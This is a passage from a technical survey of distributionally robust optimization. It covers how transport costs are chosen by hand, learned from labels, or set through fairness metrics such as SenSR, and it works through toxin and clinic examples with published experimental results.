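An isotropic cost with $\delta=1$ instead adds $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$ to the root mean squared error, and the minimizing coefficients are about 0.21 on $S$ and 0.35 on $V$. The causal feature loses 58% of its ERM weight and the spurious one only 30%. $V$ has three times the variance of $S$ and a higher correlation with $Y$ (0.82 against 0.71), so each unit of its coefficient reduces the error more, and a penalty that treats the coefficients alike shrinks it less. Standardizing $V$ first shifts the balance toward $S$, but the coefficients fall to about 0.14 and 0.10 in the original units, so the model barely uses either feature.

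### Reversing the spurious relation

Suppose that in deployment $V=-Y+\eta$, while $S$ and $Y$ behave as before. The error becomes

$$(1-a+b)^2+(1+b)^2+b^2.$$

| Training method | Weight on $S$ | Weight on $V$ | Training MSE | MSE after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.50 |
| Isotropic cost, $\delta=1$ | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 3.25 |
| Cost 100 on $S$, 1 on $V$, $\delta=1$ | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.76 | 1.44 |
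| Infinite cost on $S$, 1 on $V$, $\delta=0.25$ | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 2.20 |
| Infinite cost on $S$, 1 on $V$, $\delta=1$ | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

After the reversal, ERM and the isotropic model both have an error above 2, which is the error of a model that always predicts 0. The feature-restricted model with radius 1 has the same error as in training.

The reversal is far outside the ambiguity set, at a transport distance of 8 when the radius is 1. With $S$ and $Y$ held fixed, $V$ has to move from $Y+\eta$ to $-Y+\eta$, a shift of $2Y$, so the average squared shift is $4\,\mathbb{E}[Y^2]=8$. No other plan has a smaller average, because for given $S$ and $Y$ the two distributions of $V$ have the same shape and differ only in their center. The model's error is still the same however far $V$ moves, because the model no longer uses $V$.

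So the radius is a poor guide to the largest shift that such a model can withstand. It needs to be large enough for the penalty to remove $V$. Below that point, the radius again indicates how large a shift the model can withstand. The model trained with $\delta=0.25$ has a worst-case error of 0.83 inside its ambiguity set, lower than the 1.00 of the model without $V$, but its error after the reversal is 2.20.

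Enlarging an isotropic ambiguity set until it contains the reversal would remove the causal feature as well as the spurious one. The distance to the reversal is also 8 under the isotropic cost, which sets both coefficients to zero from $\delta=2.5$ onwards.

### The radius at which V drops out

The threshold of 1 comes from a calculation that works for any linear regression with squared loss. Let $R$ be the residual of the regression of $Y$ on $S$ alone. Give $V$ a small coefficient $b$ and readjust the coefficient on $S$. The mean squared error becomes

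$$\mathrm{Var}(R)-2b\,\mathrm{Cov}(V,R)+b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(V_\perp),$$

where $V_\perp$ is the part of $V$ that a linear function of $S$ cannot predict. Moving $b$ away from zero in the helpful direction lowers the root mean squared error at an initial rate of $|\mathrm{Cov}(V,R)|/\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$. It raises the penalty at a rate of $\sqrt\delta$. The move doesn't pay when the second rate is at least as large as the first, which means

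$$\delta\ \ge\ \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(V,R)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}.$$

The objective is convex, so if a small move away from zero doesn't lower it, a large one doesn't either. In the example, $R=\varepsilon$ and the covariance and variance are both 1. If $V$ has cost $\Lambda_{VV}$ instead of 1, the threshold is $\Lambda_{VV}$ times as large. In the version with variance $\sigma^2$, the threshold is $\sigma^2$, so the radius must be larger when the target is noisier.

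The threshold is also the smallest transport cost of changing $V$ so that it is uncorrelated with $R$. In the example, that change replaces $V$ with $V-\varepsilon=S+\eta$, at an average cost of $\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon^2]=1$. Under the new distribution, $V$ adds no information about $Y$ beyond what $S$ provides, so no model has an error below 1. Once the ambiguity set contains this distribution, every model's worst-case error is at least 1. The model that uses only $S$ has an error of 1 throughout the set, so no model has a lower worst-case error.

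Xu, Caramanis and Mannor proved a result of this kind in *Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008), long before the Wasserstein version. They let an adversary disturb each column of the data matrix up to its own limit, and showed that this is equivalent to a weighted lasso penalty. A feature then gets zero weight if some permitted disturbance makes it irrelevant. Their problem is the same as the feature-restricted one when there is one spurious feature, the adversary cannot disturb $S$, and the limit for the column of $V$ is $\sqrt{N\delta}$.

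With several spurious features the two problems differ. Xu and colleagues give every feature its own limit, so features can drop out one at a time. A quadratic transport cost makes all of them share one budget. The penalty is then the root of a weighted sum of squares, which statisticians call a group lasso penalty, and the whole group reaches zero together when

$$\delta\ \ge\ \sum_{j}\Lambda_{jj}\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(V_j,R)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}.$$

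If ten clinics each contributed a score $V_j=Y+\eta_j$ with separate noise, the threshold would be 10, because each score the adversary disturbed would count toward the radius. A radius that removes one spurious feature can therefore be far too small for a dataset with many.

With 200 training points drawn from the example, sampling error makes the computed threshold vary around 1 with a standard deviation of roughly 0.17, so a radius of exactly 1 would often leave a small coefficient on $V$. A more serious problem is that the threshold stays the same as the dataset grows, while a radius that covers only sampling error, such as the one Wang and colleagues use, shrinks and eventually becomes too small to keep $V$ out of the model.

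### Why a finite cost on S leaves something on V

Suppose that changing $S$ costs 100 instead of infinity. With $\delta=1$ the penalty is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a^2}{100}+b^2}.$$

When $a$ is not zero, this function is smooth at $b=0$ and has slope zero there. At $a=0.8$, for example, raising $b$ from 0 to 0.01 increases the penalty by only 0.0006 and lowers the root mean squared error by about 0.012. Some weight on $V$ therefore always lowers the objective, whose minimum is at about 0.81 on $S$ and 0.14 on $V$. With an infinite cost on $S$, the penalty is $|b|$, which has a corner at zero, and the same step would increase it by 0.01.

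No radius makes the coefficient $b$ on $V$ exactly zero while keeping $S$. For $b$ to be zero, $V$ would have to be uncorrelated with $Y-aS$, but their covariance is $2-a$, which stays above 1 because the penalty holds $a$ below 1. At $\delta=4$, $a$ is about 0.79 and $b$ is about 0.05, and both reach zero together at $\delta=52$. Raising the cost of $S$ to 10,000 with $\delta=1$ still leaves a coefficient of about 0.04 on $V$. A coefficient this small may do little harm if the shift is moderate, but the error it causes has no upper limit as $V$ moves farther.

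Ordinary training on pooled data from several environments also leaves some weight on $V$. In *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019) add a shift $I$ to $V$ that differs between environments and calculate that least squares gives $V$ a coefficient of $1/(2+\mathrm{Var}(I))$, which is 0.1 when the shifts have a variance of 8. More variation in the training shifts reduces this coefficient, but no finite variance makes it zero.

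### Strong interventions and the causal predictor

The model with weights 1 and 0 is also the causal predictor, which uses the direct causes of $Y$ in the way that they produce it. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) connects this predictor with worst-case error over all environments that neither act directly on $Y$ nor alter the mechanism that produces $Y$ from its causes. These environments may change the features by any amount. Among linear models, the causal coefficients minimize the largest mean squared error over them. In the example, an environment could set $V$ to any value, such as a million, for everybody, so any model with a nonzero $b$ has an unbounded worst-case error. If the model leaves out $V$, any coefficient on $S$ other than 1 also makes the worst-case error unbounded, because $S$ can take extreme values too. Arjovsky and colleagues accordingly note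 that the rule with weights 1 and 0 is the only one whose worst-case error is finite.

Unlimited shifts are sufficient for this result but not necessary. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2021) studies models in which hidden variables may influence both the features and the target. It proves that the causal function has the smallest worst-case error if the set of possible interventions contains at least one that makes the features independent of those hidden variables, called a confounding-removing intervention. It also shows how to put a model like the present one into this form. Here $\varepsilon$ affects $Y$ directly and $V$ through $Y$, so it can serve as the hidden variable. Replacing $V$ with $S+\eta$ removes the dependence between $V$ and $\varepsilon$. This is the change with transport cost 1, so a feature-restricted ambiguity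 set yields the causal predictor once its radius is large enough to include a confounding-removing intervention.

Another of their results is that, for linear models, the causal function is the only solution when interventions create unbounded variation in every direction of the feature space. A cost that keeps $S$ fixed allows no variation along $S$, so this result does not apply, and the coefficient on $S$ has to come from the training data.

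Removing the spurious feature reduces accuracy when shifts are mild. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, describe the causal predictor as conservative, with poor accuracy on moderately perturbed data. In the example, if $V=\alpha Y+\eta$ in deployment, ERM has a lower error than the causal predictor for every $\alpha$ between about 0.38 and 2.62. If the relation between $V$ and $Y$ weakens, it has to lose more than 60% of its strength before dropping $V$ lowers the error. Christiansen and colleagues prove that a model designed for a limited set of interventions never has a larger worst-case error than the causal function within that set, but can do worse outside it. The feature-restricted model with $\delta=0.25$ illustrates both results, with an error of 0.83 inside its set and 2.20 after the reversal.

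### When the limit is only the best predictor from S

Past the threshold, a feature-restricted cost gives the same model as ERM on the features whose changes have infinite cost. In the example this is the causal predictor because $\varepsilon$ is independent of $S$. Hidden confounding breaks that condition. Let $H$, $\nu$ and $\varepsilon$ be independent with variance 1, and let

$$S=H+\nu,\qquad Y=S+H+\varepsilon,$$

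where nobody records $H$. The causal effect of $S$ on $Y$ is 1. Regression on $S$ gives a coefficient of 1.5, because a high $S$ also indicates a high $H$. A cost that holds $S$ and $Y$ in place preserves this association in every distribution of the ambiguity set, so the learner ends at 1.5 whatever the radius. If an intervention then sets $S$ independently of $H$, the error is $2+0.25\,\mathrm{Var}(S)$, compared with 2 for the causal coefficient. At $\mathrm{Var}(S)=100$ that is 27 against 2.

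The causal coefficient isn't always the best choice, though. *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (Oberst, Thams and colleagues, 2021) works through a medical version in which $H$ is socioeconomic status, $S$ is current health and $Y$ is a later outcome. If the spread of $H$ grows without limit, the best coefficient is the causal effect plus the ratio of $H$'s effect on $Y$ to its effect on $S$. With the numbers above, this is 2, and $H$ cancels out of the prediction error. For the same data, the best coefficient is therefore 1 if deployment changes $S$ directly, 2 if it changes $H$ drastically, and 1.5 if it changes neither. A feature-restricted cost gives 1.5, and no choice of radius or of cost on $V$ will give the other two.

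The limit also differs from the causal predictor when some of the protected features are stable without being causes. Suppose the first example also includes a second effect of $Y$, a laboratory value $W=Y+\omega$, where $\omega$ is independent noise with variance 1, and every clinic uses the same laboratory. If $S$ and $W$ both have infinite cost, $V$ drops out at $\delta=0.5$. The remaining model puts a weight of 0.5 on each of $S$ and $W$, and its error is 0.5 however $V$ changes. The causal predictor's error is 1, so using only the causes would double the error for no benefit, provided the laboratory doesn't change its method.

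Pfister and colleagues call the best set of this kind the *stable blanket*. It contains the direct causes of $Y$ and may contain other features whose relation to $Y$ does not change under the interventions. *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (2026) describes it as the smallest set of predictors that are unaffected by the relevant interventions and together retain the information needed for stable prediction of $Y$.

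*Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) compares the two kinds of predictor when people react to the model. In the paper's example, an insurer sets premiums using a car's safety features, which affect the risk of a claim, and its color, which only correlates with that risk. A customer can then get a lower premium by choosing another color, without lowering the risk. For two common classes of customer goals, Kühne and colleagues prove that a predictor based on the stable blanket serves the insurer at least as well as one based on the causes. Under further conditions, the stable-blanket predictor also has the smallest worst-case error of all predictors. They show that these conditions cannot be dropped in general.

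Their definition of the stable blanket excludes the effects of $Y$ that an intervention targets and everything downstream of them. Assigning costs feature by feature can miss these downstream features. Suppose a hospital computes a triage index $U$ from the clinic's score $V$, so that $U=V+\xi$, where $\xi$ is additional independent noise with variance 1. Because the formula for $U$ never changes, giving $U$ an infinite cost may look safe. The learner then drops $V$ but puts a weight of 1/3 on $U$. When the relation between $V$ and $Y$ reverses, so does the relation between $U$ and $Y$, and the error rises from 0.67 to 2.44.

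A correct list of causes is not enough if the model cannot represent how those causes determine the outcome. In the regression problem of Liu and colleagues, $Y=5S+S^2+\varepsilon$. The best slope for a linear model with an intercept is 5 when $S$ is normal with mean 0, and 9 when the mean is 2. An infinite cost on $S$ keeps its distribution fixed at the training distribution, so the learner keeps the slope that suited the training population. If the model is flexible enough to fit the curve and the noise is independent of $S$, the error stays at $\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)$ wherever $S$ moves within the range that the training data covered.

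## Costs learned from labels (2017–2019)

Every cost in the toxin example required knowing that $S$ is causal and $V$ is spurious. In 2017, Blanchet and colleagues proposed estimating the cost matrix $\Lambda$ from the labelled training data instead, and they published the final version of the paper in 2019. Researchers had previously used the data to set the center of the ambiguity set, and often its radius, but had chosen its shape by hand.

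### From labelled pairs to a cost matrix

The estimate comes from metric learning, which fits a distance function to examples of points that should lie close together or far apart. Blanchet and colleagues build on the version that Xing, Jordan and colleagues (2002) developed for clustering in *Distance Metric Learning with Application to Clustering with Side-Information*. In that version, a user supplies pairs of points that they consider similar. Blanchet and colleagues note that the pairs can come from outside knowledge, but in their experiments they take them from the class labels.

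They standardize the features and find the $k$ nearest neighbors of each training point. A point and a near neighbor with the same label form a pair in the set $\mathcal{M}$. Two points with different labels form a pair in the set $\mathcal{N}$. The matrix $\Lambda$ then solves

$$\min_{\Lambda\succeq 0}\ \sum_{(i,k)\in\mathcal{M}}(x_i-x_k)^\top\Lambda(x_i-x_k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{(i,k)\in\mathcal{N}}(x_i-x_k)^\top\Lambda(x_i-x_k)\ \ge\ 1.$$

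The solution keeps same-label neighbors close and points with different labels apart. The constraint rules out $\Lambda=0$, which would make every distance zero. The number 1 is arbitrary, because multiplying $\Lambda$ and the radius by the same factor leaves the ambiguity set unchanged.

The learned matrix defines the squared Mahalanobis cost, with labels held fixed, and five-fold cross-validation on the training data determines the radius. Suppose the label depends only on the first of two features. Points with different labels then differ mainly in the first feature, so changing it has a high transport cost. Changing the second feature has a low transport cost, so the dual penalty falls mostly on the second coefficient. Metric learning thus provides the penalty weights for adaptive ridge regression.

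Heavily penalizing features that barely separate the classes is a sensible guard against sampling error. With 30 features and 40 training points, some features will seem useful by chance.

### Costs after a nonlinear feature map

A fixed matrix $\Lambda$ assigns the same cost to a given change wherever the point starts. Blanchet and colleagues illustrate a case where this works badly. The points lie along a curve that bends back on itself, so two points from different classes can be close in a straight line but far apart along the curve.

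Their remedy is to apply a continuous map $\Phi$ to the features, learn $\Lambda$ on the mapped data, and use the cost

$$c\big((x,y),(x',y)\big)=\big(\Phi(x)-\Phi(x')\big)^\top\Lambda\,\big(\Phi(x)-\Phi(x')\big).$$

The map $\Phi$ must send different points to different values, since otherwise some changes would have zero cost. In the experiments, $\Phi$ consists of linear and quadratic terms. For a single feature with $\Phi(x)=(x,x^2)$ and $\Lambda$ equal to the identity, moving from 0 to 1 costs $1+1=2$, and moving from 3 to 4 costs $1+49=50$.

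The prediction model remains linear in the original features, so the closed-form penalty no longer applies. Blanchet and colleagues therefore return to the dual problem. They replace the search for the worst alteration of each point with a smooth average over randomly drawn alterations, weighted toward those with a high net gain, and solve the resulting problem with stochastic gradient descent.

### Results on six small training sets

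Blanchet and colleagues used six two-class datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection of benchmark data, and split each at random into training and test data 200 times. They compared logistic regression with a learned cost against unpenalized logistic regression and L1-penalized logistic regression, whose penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute coefficients. Four of the datasets show the range of results. The entries are mean test accuracies in percent, with the standard deviation across splits.

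| Dataset | Training / test points | No penalty | L1 penalty | Learned cost | Learned cost, nonlinear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 40 / 329 | 76.2 ± 6.1 | 92.9 ± 2.3 | 95.4 ± 1.5 | 95.5 ± 1.6 |
| QSAR biodegradation | 80 / 475 | 70.1 ± 4.0 | 64.6 ± 3.6 | 73.3 ± 2.6 | 73.6 ± 2.7 |
| Spambase | 150 / 2,951 | 78.9 ± 3.5 | 81.1 ± 3.4 | 88.7 ± 1.1 | 88.9 ± 0.9 |
| MiniBooNE | 30 / 125,034 | 67.8 ± 5.9 | 71.7 ± 4.1 | 71.4 ± 3.2 | 71.6 ± 5.4 |

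On MiniBooNE, a particle-physics dataset, the learned cost did not improve accuracy over the L1 penalty, but it lowered the average logistic loss on the test data from 0.91 to 0.61, so the predicted probabilities were better.

The L1 baseline performed poorly on MiniBooNE and QSAR, where its logistic loss was higher than $\log 2\approx 0.69$, the loss of a model that gives every case a probability of one half. On QSAR, its loss was 0.755 and it was less accurate than regression with no penalty. The comparison also changes both the norm and the weighting, since an L1 penalty corresponds to a maximum-norm cost and the learned penalty to a weighted Euclidean one. The experiments leave out the natural control, an unweighted Euclidean cost, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from learning $\Lambda$.

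*Semi-supervised Learning based on Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Blanchet and Kang, 2017) restricts the adversary to feature values that occur in the labelled or unlabelled data. The method's accuracies on the four datasets are within half a percentage point of those for the learned linear cost, although it used between 200 and 5,000 additional unlabelled points.

Because the splits are random, training and test data come from the same distribution. Blanchet and colleagues kept the training sets small so that the sample would differ noticeably from the population. The results are evidence that a learned cost can reduce overfitting, but they don't show whether it helps when the distribution itself shifts, as when a hospital changes its scanner.

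### Allowing for wrong pairs

A matrix estimated from a few dozen points is noisy. A companion paper, *Doubly Robust Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Blanchet, Kang and colleagues, 2017), adds a safeguard for pairs in the wrong set. The method assumes that only a share $\alpha$ of the pairs is reliable, with no information about which ones, and chooses $\Lambda$ for the worst case.

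Given the current $\Lambda$, the algorithm selects the share $\alpha$ of same-label pairs that are farthest apart and the share $\alpha$ of different-label pairs that are closest together. It then refits $\Lambda$ to those difficult pairs and repeats both steps until $\Lambda$ stops changing. A second version uses triplets, in which the first point should be closer to the second than to the third. As Chen and Paschalidis describe it, the second point shares the first one's label and the third does not. Where labels don't settle the order, the second point is the one nearer to the first in Euclidean distance.

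With $\alpha=90\%$, the pair version had an accuracy of 73.6 ± 2.5% on QSAR and 89.0 ± 0.8% on Spambase. Both averages were nearly the same as before, with slightly less spread. On MiniBooNE, the average fell to 70.9% and the standard deviation fell from 3.2 to 2.5 points. The companion paper describes the results at $\alpha=50\%$ as moving toward those of the L1 penalty. The movement is small, with accuracy on QSAR at 73.3%, still far from the L1 model's 64.6%.

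The safeguard deals with errors in the pairs, but a dataset full of correctly labelled photographs of waterbirds over water can mislead the learner even if every pair is correct.

### A spurious feature that separates the labels

The objective itself shows which features become expensive. Let $A_j$ be the sum of squared differences in feature $j$ over the same-label pairs, and $B_j$ the same sum over the different-label pairs. For a diagonal $\Lambda$ the problem is

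$$\min_{\Lambda_{jj}\ge 0}\ \sum_j\Lambda_{jj}A_j\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_j\Lambda_{jj}B_j\ge 1.$$

Each unit of cost on feature $j$ adds $A_j$ to the objective and $B_j$ to the constraint. Putting the whole cost on the feature with the largest ratio $B_j/A_j$ therefore satisfies the constraint with the smallest objective. This ratio is large when a feature differs a lot between the classes and little within them. It does not depend on whether the feature causes the label, results from it, or is only correlated with it in this dataset.

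Suppose a clinic has data on eight patients, four ill and four healthy. As before, $S$ is exposure to the toxin and $V$ is the clinic's score, both measured relative to the average. The ill patients have $(S,V)=(5,4),(5,2),(1,4)$ and $(1,2)$, and the healthy patients have the same values with both signs reversed. Either feature alone classifies every patient correctly, because both are positive for ill patients and negative for healthy ones. Each patient's two nearest neighbors have the same label as the patient. Pairing each patient with these two neighbors gives these sums.

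| | Exposure $S$ | Score $V$ |
|---|---|---|
| Same-label pairs, $A_j$ | 64 | 16 |
| Different-label pairs, $B_j$ | 704 | 608 |
| Ratio $B_j/A_j$ | 11 | 38 |

The clinic's score $V$ varies less within each class than the cause $S$, so a diagonal $\Lambda$ puts the whole cost on $V$ and none on $S$. The learner must drop any feature with zero cost, so the robust model would discard the cause and keep the score.

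Off-diagonal entries soften this only a little. Alipanahi, Biggs and Ghodsi (2008) point out in *Distance Metric Learning VS. Fisher Discriminant Analysis* that squared distances in the constraint always lead to a rank-one matrix. Up to scale, this matrix is $\Lambda=ww^\top$, so the transport cost depends only on changes in $w^\top x$. Here $w=(1,4)$, so a change in the score costs 16 times as much as an equal change in exposure, or about 12 times as much after standardization. Xing and colleagues left the distances in their constraint unsquared to avoid rank-one solutions, but for these eight patients their constraint gives the same $w$.

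Raising exposure by 4 and lowering the score by 1 leaves $w^\top x$ unchanged, so it has zero transport cost. A linear model's worst-case error is finite only if such changes don't affect its predictions, so its coefficients on exposure and the score must be in the ratio 1 to 4. Least squares on the same data, with the labels coded as 1 and −1, already gives that ratio. Robust training can shrink both coefficients together, but it can't shift weight from the score to exposure at any radius.

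If a second clinic uses the opposite scoring convention, $V$ changes sign. The model $S+4V$ then misclassifies all eight patients, while a model that uses exposure alone still classifies them all correctly.

The companion paper notes that people often add a regularization term to metric learning. This can spread the cost over more features, but it adds no information about which of them will shift. Cross-validation doesn't help either, because the held-out patients come from the same clinic and the score works just as well for them.

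Learned costs protect the causal feature when that feature happens to separate the classes best. In the simplified bird problem, same-label pairs never differ in the bird but sometimes differ in the background, so the method puts the whole cost on the bird. This result depends on how strongly the bird and the background are each associated with the label, and a noisier measurement of the bird could reverse it.

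Later work that ties the cost more closely to the loss has the same difficulty. Ohnemus, Fochesato and colleagues (2025), in *Loss-aware distributionally robust optimization via trainable optimal transport ambiguity sets*, object that learning the cost in a separate step can make decisions too conservative. Their method adjusts the cost and the model together. It resamples the training data to estimate which ambiguity sets are likely to contain the distribution behind the data, and among those it looks for the set with the lowest worst-case loss. The changes that would hurt the model most therefore tend to get a high transport cost, including changes to a clinic's score if the model depends on it.

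### What the labels leave out

More patients from the first clinic would make the estimates of the two ratios more precise but would not solve the problem. The same eight rows could also have come from a place where the second column records the cause and the first records a score assigned afterwards. The two cases require opposite transport costs, and no procedure that uses only these rows can distinguish them.

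The missing information must be about which features can change. It could be knowledge that clinics score patients differently, or that the score comes after the illness. It could also be data from the second clinic, which metric learning can use without anyone naming the spurious feature. Suppose both clinics score the same eight patients, and each patient's two records are added as a same-label pair. The two records agree on exposure and differ in the score by 4 or 8. The eight new pairs raise $A_V$ from 16 to 336 and leave $A_S$ at 64, so the ratio for the score falls from 38 to 1.8 while the ratio for exposure stays at 11.

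The learned combination changes from $S+4V$ to about $S+0.16V$, so the transport cost of a change in exposure is now nearly 40 times that of an equal change in the score. A model with these proportions classifies all eight patients correctly at both clinics. The algorithm and labels are unchanged, but the new pairs show that a patient's score can change while the illness does not.

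## Costs set by people who name the features that may change (2017–2023)

Someone who knows that clinics score patients differently can build this into the transport cost without waiting for data from a second clinic. Much of the early work on such costs comes from research on fairness, where people name features they want a model to ignore. For example, a lender may want a model to ignore gender, even though gender might predict income equally well in every region. The mathematics is the same in both cases, with the named features given a low transport cost.

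### A metric that ignores sensitive directions

Individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2011, requires a model to treat similar people similarly. It needs a *fair metric*, a distance between people that counts only the differences relevant to the task. The distance between two applicants with the same qualifications but different genders should be about zero.

Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training Individually Fair ML Models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, turned the fair metric into a transport cost. Their method, SenSR, starts from a set of *sensitive directions* in feature space, along which differences should not matter. Let $\Pi$ be the matrix that projects a change $\Delta$ onto the space these directions span. With labels held fixed, the cost is

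$$c=\Delta^\top(I-\Pi)\Delta.$$

This is a Mahalanobis cost with $\Lambda=I-\Pi$. The cost is zero for movement along a sensitive direction and equals the squared distance for movement perpendicular to all sensitive directions.

As with any change that costs nothing, a linear model with unbounded features that relies on a sensitive direction has an infinite worst-case loss, whatever the radius. The learner therefore has to solve

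$$\min_{\beta:\ \Pi\beta=0}\ \sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}(\beta)}+\sqrt{\delta}\,\|\beta\|_2,$$

which amounts to deleting the sensitive directions and training with an isotropic cost on what remains.

In the toxin example, let changes to the clinic's score $V$ be free and changes to exposure $S$ have unit cost. The coefficient on $V$ is then zero at every radius, and the coefficient on $S$ is

$$a=1-\sqrt{\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}}\quad\text{for }\delta\le 0.5,$$

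and zero for any larger radius. It is 0.90 at $\delta=0.01$ and 0.50 at $\delta=0.2$. With an infinite cost on $S$, a large radius was needed to remove $V$ and did $S$ no harm. With a free $V$, a large radius only damages $S$, so the radius should be small. Yurochkin and colleagues set it to 0.1 in one experiment and 0.001 in the other.

A neural network can depend on a sensitive direction in one region but not in another, and its inputs usually have a limited range, so the worst-case loss is usually finite. Training penalizes the network for its highest loss at any point the adversary can reach from the training example along the sensitive directions.

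### Finding the directions

Deleting a gender column leaves traces of gender in other columns, such as "husband" under family relationship. SenSR handles these proxies by fitting a logistic regression that predicts the sensitive attribute from the other features, then adding the vector of coefficients to the sensitive directions. This step requires the attribute for only a subset of people, and training and deployment don't require it.

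However, the coefficients of such a regression are a questionable guide to how features move. Suppose a hospital deletes $V$ but keeps the triage index $U=V+\xi$ computed from it. When clinics change their scoring, $U$ moves and $S$ does not, so only $U$ should be free. Regressing $V$ on $S$ and $U$ gives coefficients of 1/3 and 2/3. Making the direction of these coefficients free forces the model's weights on $S$ and $U$ into the ratio −2 to 1, and the best such model sets both to zero, with an error of 2. A model that uses $S$ alone has an error of 1. If the hospital standardizes the features first, the best permitted weights are about 0.92 on $S$ and −0.12 on $U$, and the error is 1.31.

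Groups of comparable examples avoid this problem because the differences within a group show how the features vary when nothing relevant changes. Yurochkin and colleagues use personal names, which should not affect whether a text sounds positive or negative. They represent each name by its word embedding, a vector of 300 numbers learned from large amounts of text. They subtract the average embedding of all the names, then take the 50 directions in which the embeddings vary most. In the hospital's case, two clinics' records of the same patient differ only in $U$, so the method would find the right direction.

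The members of each group must differ mainly along the sensitive directions. In *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) bound the error in the estimated projector by a sampling term, which shrinks with more data, plus a bias term of $1/(r-1)$, which more data of the same kind doesn't reduce. Here $r$ is the variance along the weakest sensitive direction divided by the largest variance from all other sources. At $r=11$ the bias term is 0.1. At $r=2$ it is 1, so the bound guarantees nothing, because two projectors can never differ by more than 1.

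For messier judgements, Mukherjee and colleagues ask people whether two examples are comparable and fit a full matrix $\Lambda$ to the answers. In their model, the probability of a yes is $2/(1+e^d)$, where $d$ is the squared distance between the examples under $\Lambda$, so the probability is 1 for identical examples and falls as the distance grows. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019) instead learns a metric from people's absolute ratings, on the grounds that these often already exist and relative judgements may be harder to obtain.

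### Training and its guarantee

SenSR trains a network much as Sinha and colleagues did, by altering each example through gradient ascent and then updating the network on the altered example with its original label. They fixed $\lambda$, but SenSR adjusts it to keep to a chosen radius. It raises $\lambda$ if the average transport cost of the alterations in a batch is more than the radius allows, and lowers $\lambda$ if the average is less.

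The search for the worst alteration first moves only along the sensitive directions, which have zero transport cost, and then takes small steps in every direction with a penalty for transport cost. Yurochkin and colleagues found that large steps in the first phase did no apparent harm, but steps that were too small could leave the unfairness in place. Overly large steps in the second phase could stop the network from learning the task. Raising $\lambda$ cannot make the search objective concave along a direction with zero transport cost, so gradient ascent may miss the worst alteration.

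The paper also proves that the worst-case loss on the training data approaches the worst-case loss on the population, even if the fair metric contains errors. The term for those errors is proportional to $1/\sqrt\delta$, so they matter more when the radius is small. The proof assumes that the loss of every candidate model changes by at most a fixed multiple of the fair distance. Under the projector cost, that distance is zero between points that differ only in sensitive directions, so the theorem covers only models whose loss already ignores those directions.

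### Results on names and incomes

In the sentiment experiment, Yurochkin and colleagues trained a network to classify words as positive or negative and applied it to 94 names typical of white or Black Americans. The race gap is the difference between the two groups' average scores, and the gender gap compares female and male names. They also compared the scores of two sentences, one proposing to get Italian food and the other Mexican food.

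| Training method | Accuracy (%) | Race gap | Gender gap | Cuisine gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 95 | 7.01 | 5.59 | 4.10 |
| Isotropic cost | 94 | 3.88 | 1.42 | 1.33 |
| Sensitive directions deleted | 94 | 1.00 | 1.99 | 1.70 |
| SenSR, directions from baby names | 94 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| SenSR, directions from the test names | 93 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 1.11 |

Deleting the 50 directions left sizeable gaps, which must come from parts of the embeddings outside those directions. SenSR also discourages the use of these parts, because its small budget allows some movement outside the directions. In the last row, the directions come from the 94 test names themselves. This nearly closes the gaps between names, but the cuisine gap is almost five times as large as when the directions come from about 11,000 New York baby names. Yurochkin and colleagues call this fairness over-fitting and warn against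 expert lists that are too specific.

The second experiment used the Adult dataset, in which the task is to predict whether each of 45,222 people earns at least $50,000 a year. The sensitive directions were the gender column, the race column and the coefficients of a regression predicting gender. To test whether predictions depended on a proxy for gender, Yurochkin and colleagues made two copies of each record, one marked "husband" and the other "wife", and counted how often both received the same prediction. The predictions matched for 84.8% of pairs with ERM, 86.8% after deleting the sensitive directions and 93.4% with SenSR. Deleting the sensitive directions did make predictions perfectly consistent when the gender and race columns were changed.

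Removing the named columns and the best linear predictor of gender therefore did not eliminate the proxy. Penalizing small moves in the remaining directions weakened it further, but balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies in the two income classes, fell from 82.9% to 78.9%. Mukherjee and colleagues did somewhat better with a metric learned from pairs of people, counting two people as comparable if they had different genders and the same income class. With this metric, SenSR reached a spouse consistency of 96.6% and a balanced accuracy of 79.4%.

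These experiments, like the tests of costs learned from labels, use training and test data from the same distribution. They show that predictions change less when a named feature changes, and how much accuracy is lost as a result, but they don't test whether accuracy improves after a shift.

Yurochkin and Sun (2020), in *SenSeI*, object that SenSR ties fairness to accuracy because it trains the model to predict the correct label on every altered example. Their successor method keeps the ordinary training loss and adds a penalty on the largest average change in the model's output that the adversary can cause within its budget. The user can set the weight of this penalty separately. The altered examples need no labels, which helps when it is unclear whether the original label still applies after the alteration.

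### Pairs that show the same object

In images, the feature that may change is often hard to write down as a direction. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, instead use some images that show the same object, such as several photographs of one person. They divide the hidden factors behind an image into *core* features, whose distribution within a class stays the same, and *style* features, such as posture, brightness or image quality, whose distribution can change. In their model, the class produces the image, so core features are stable but do not cause the class.

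Let $G_1,\dots,G_m$ be the groups of images that share both class and identity, where most groups contain a single image. The method minimizes

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell(\beta;z_i)+\rho\,\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\frac{1}{|G_j|}\sum_{i\in G_j}\big(f_\beta(x_i)-\bar f_j\big)^2,$$

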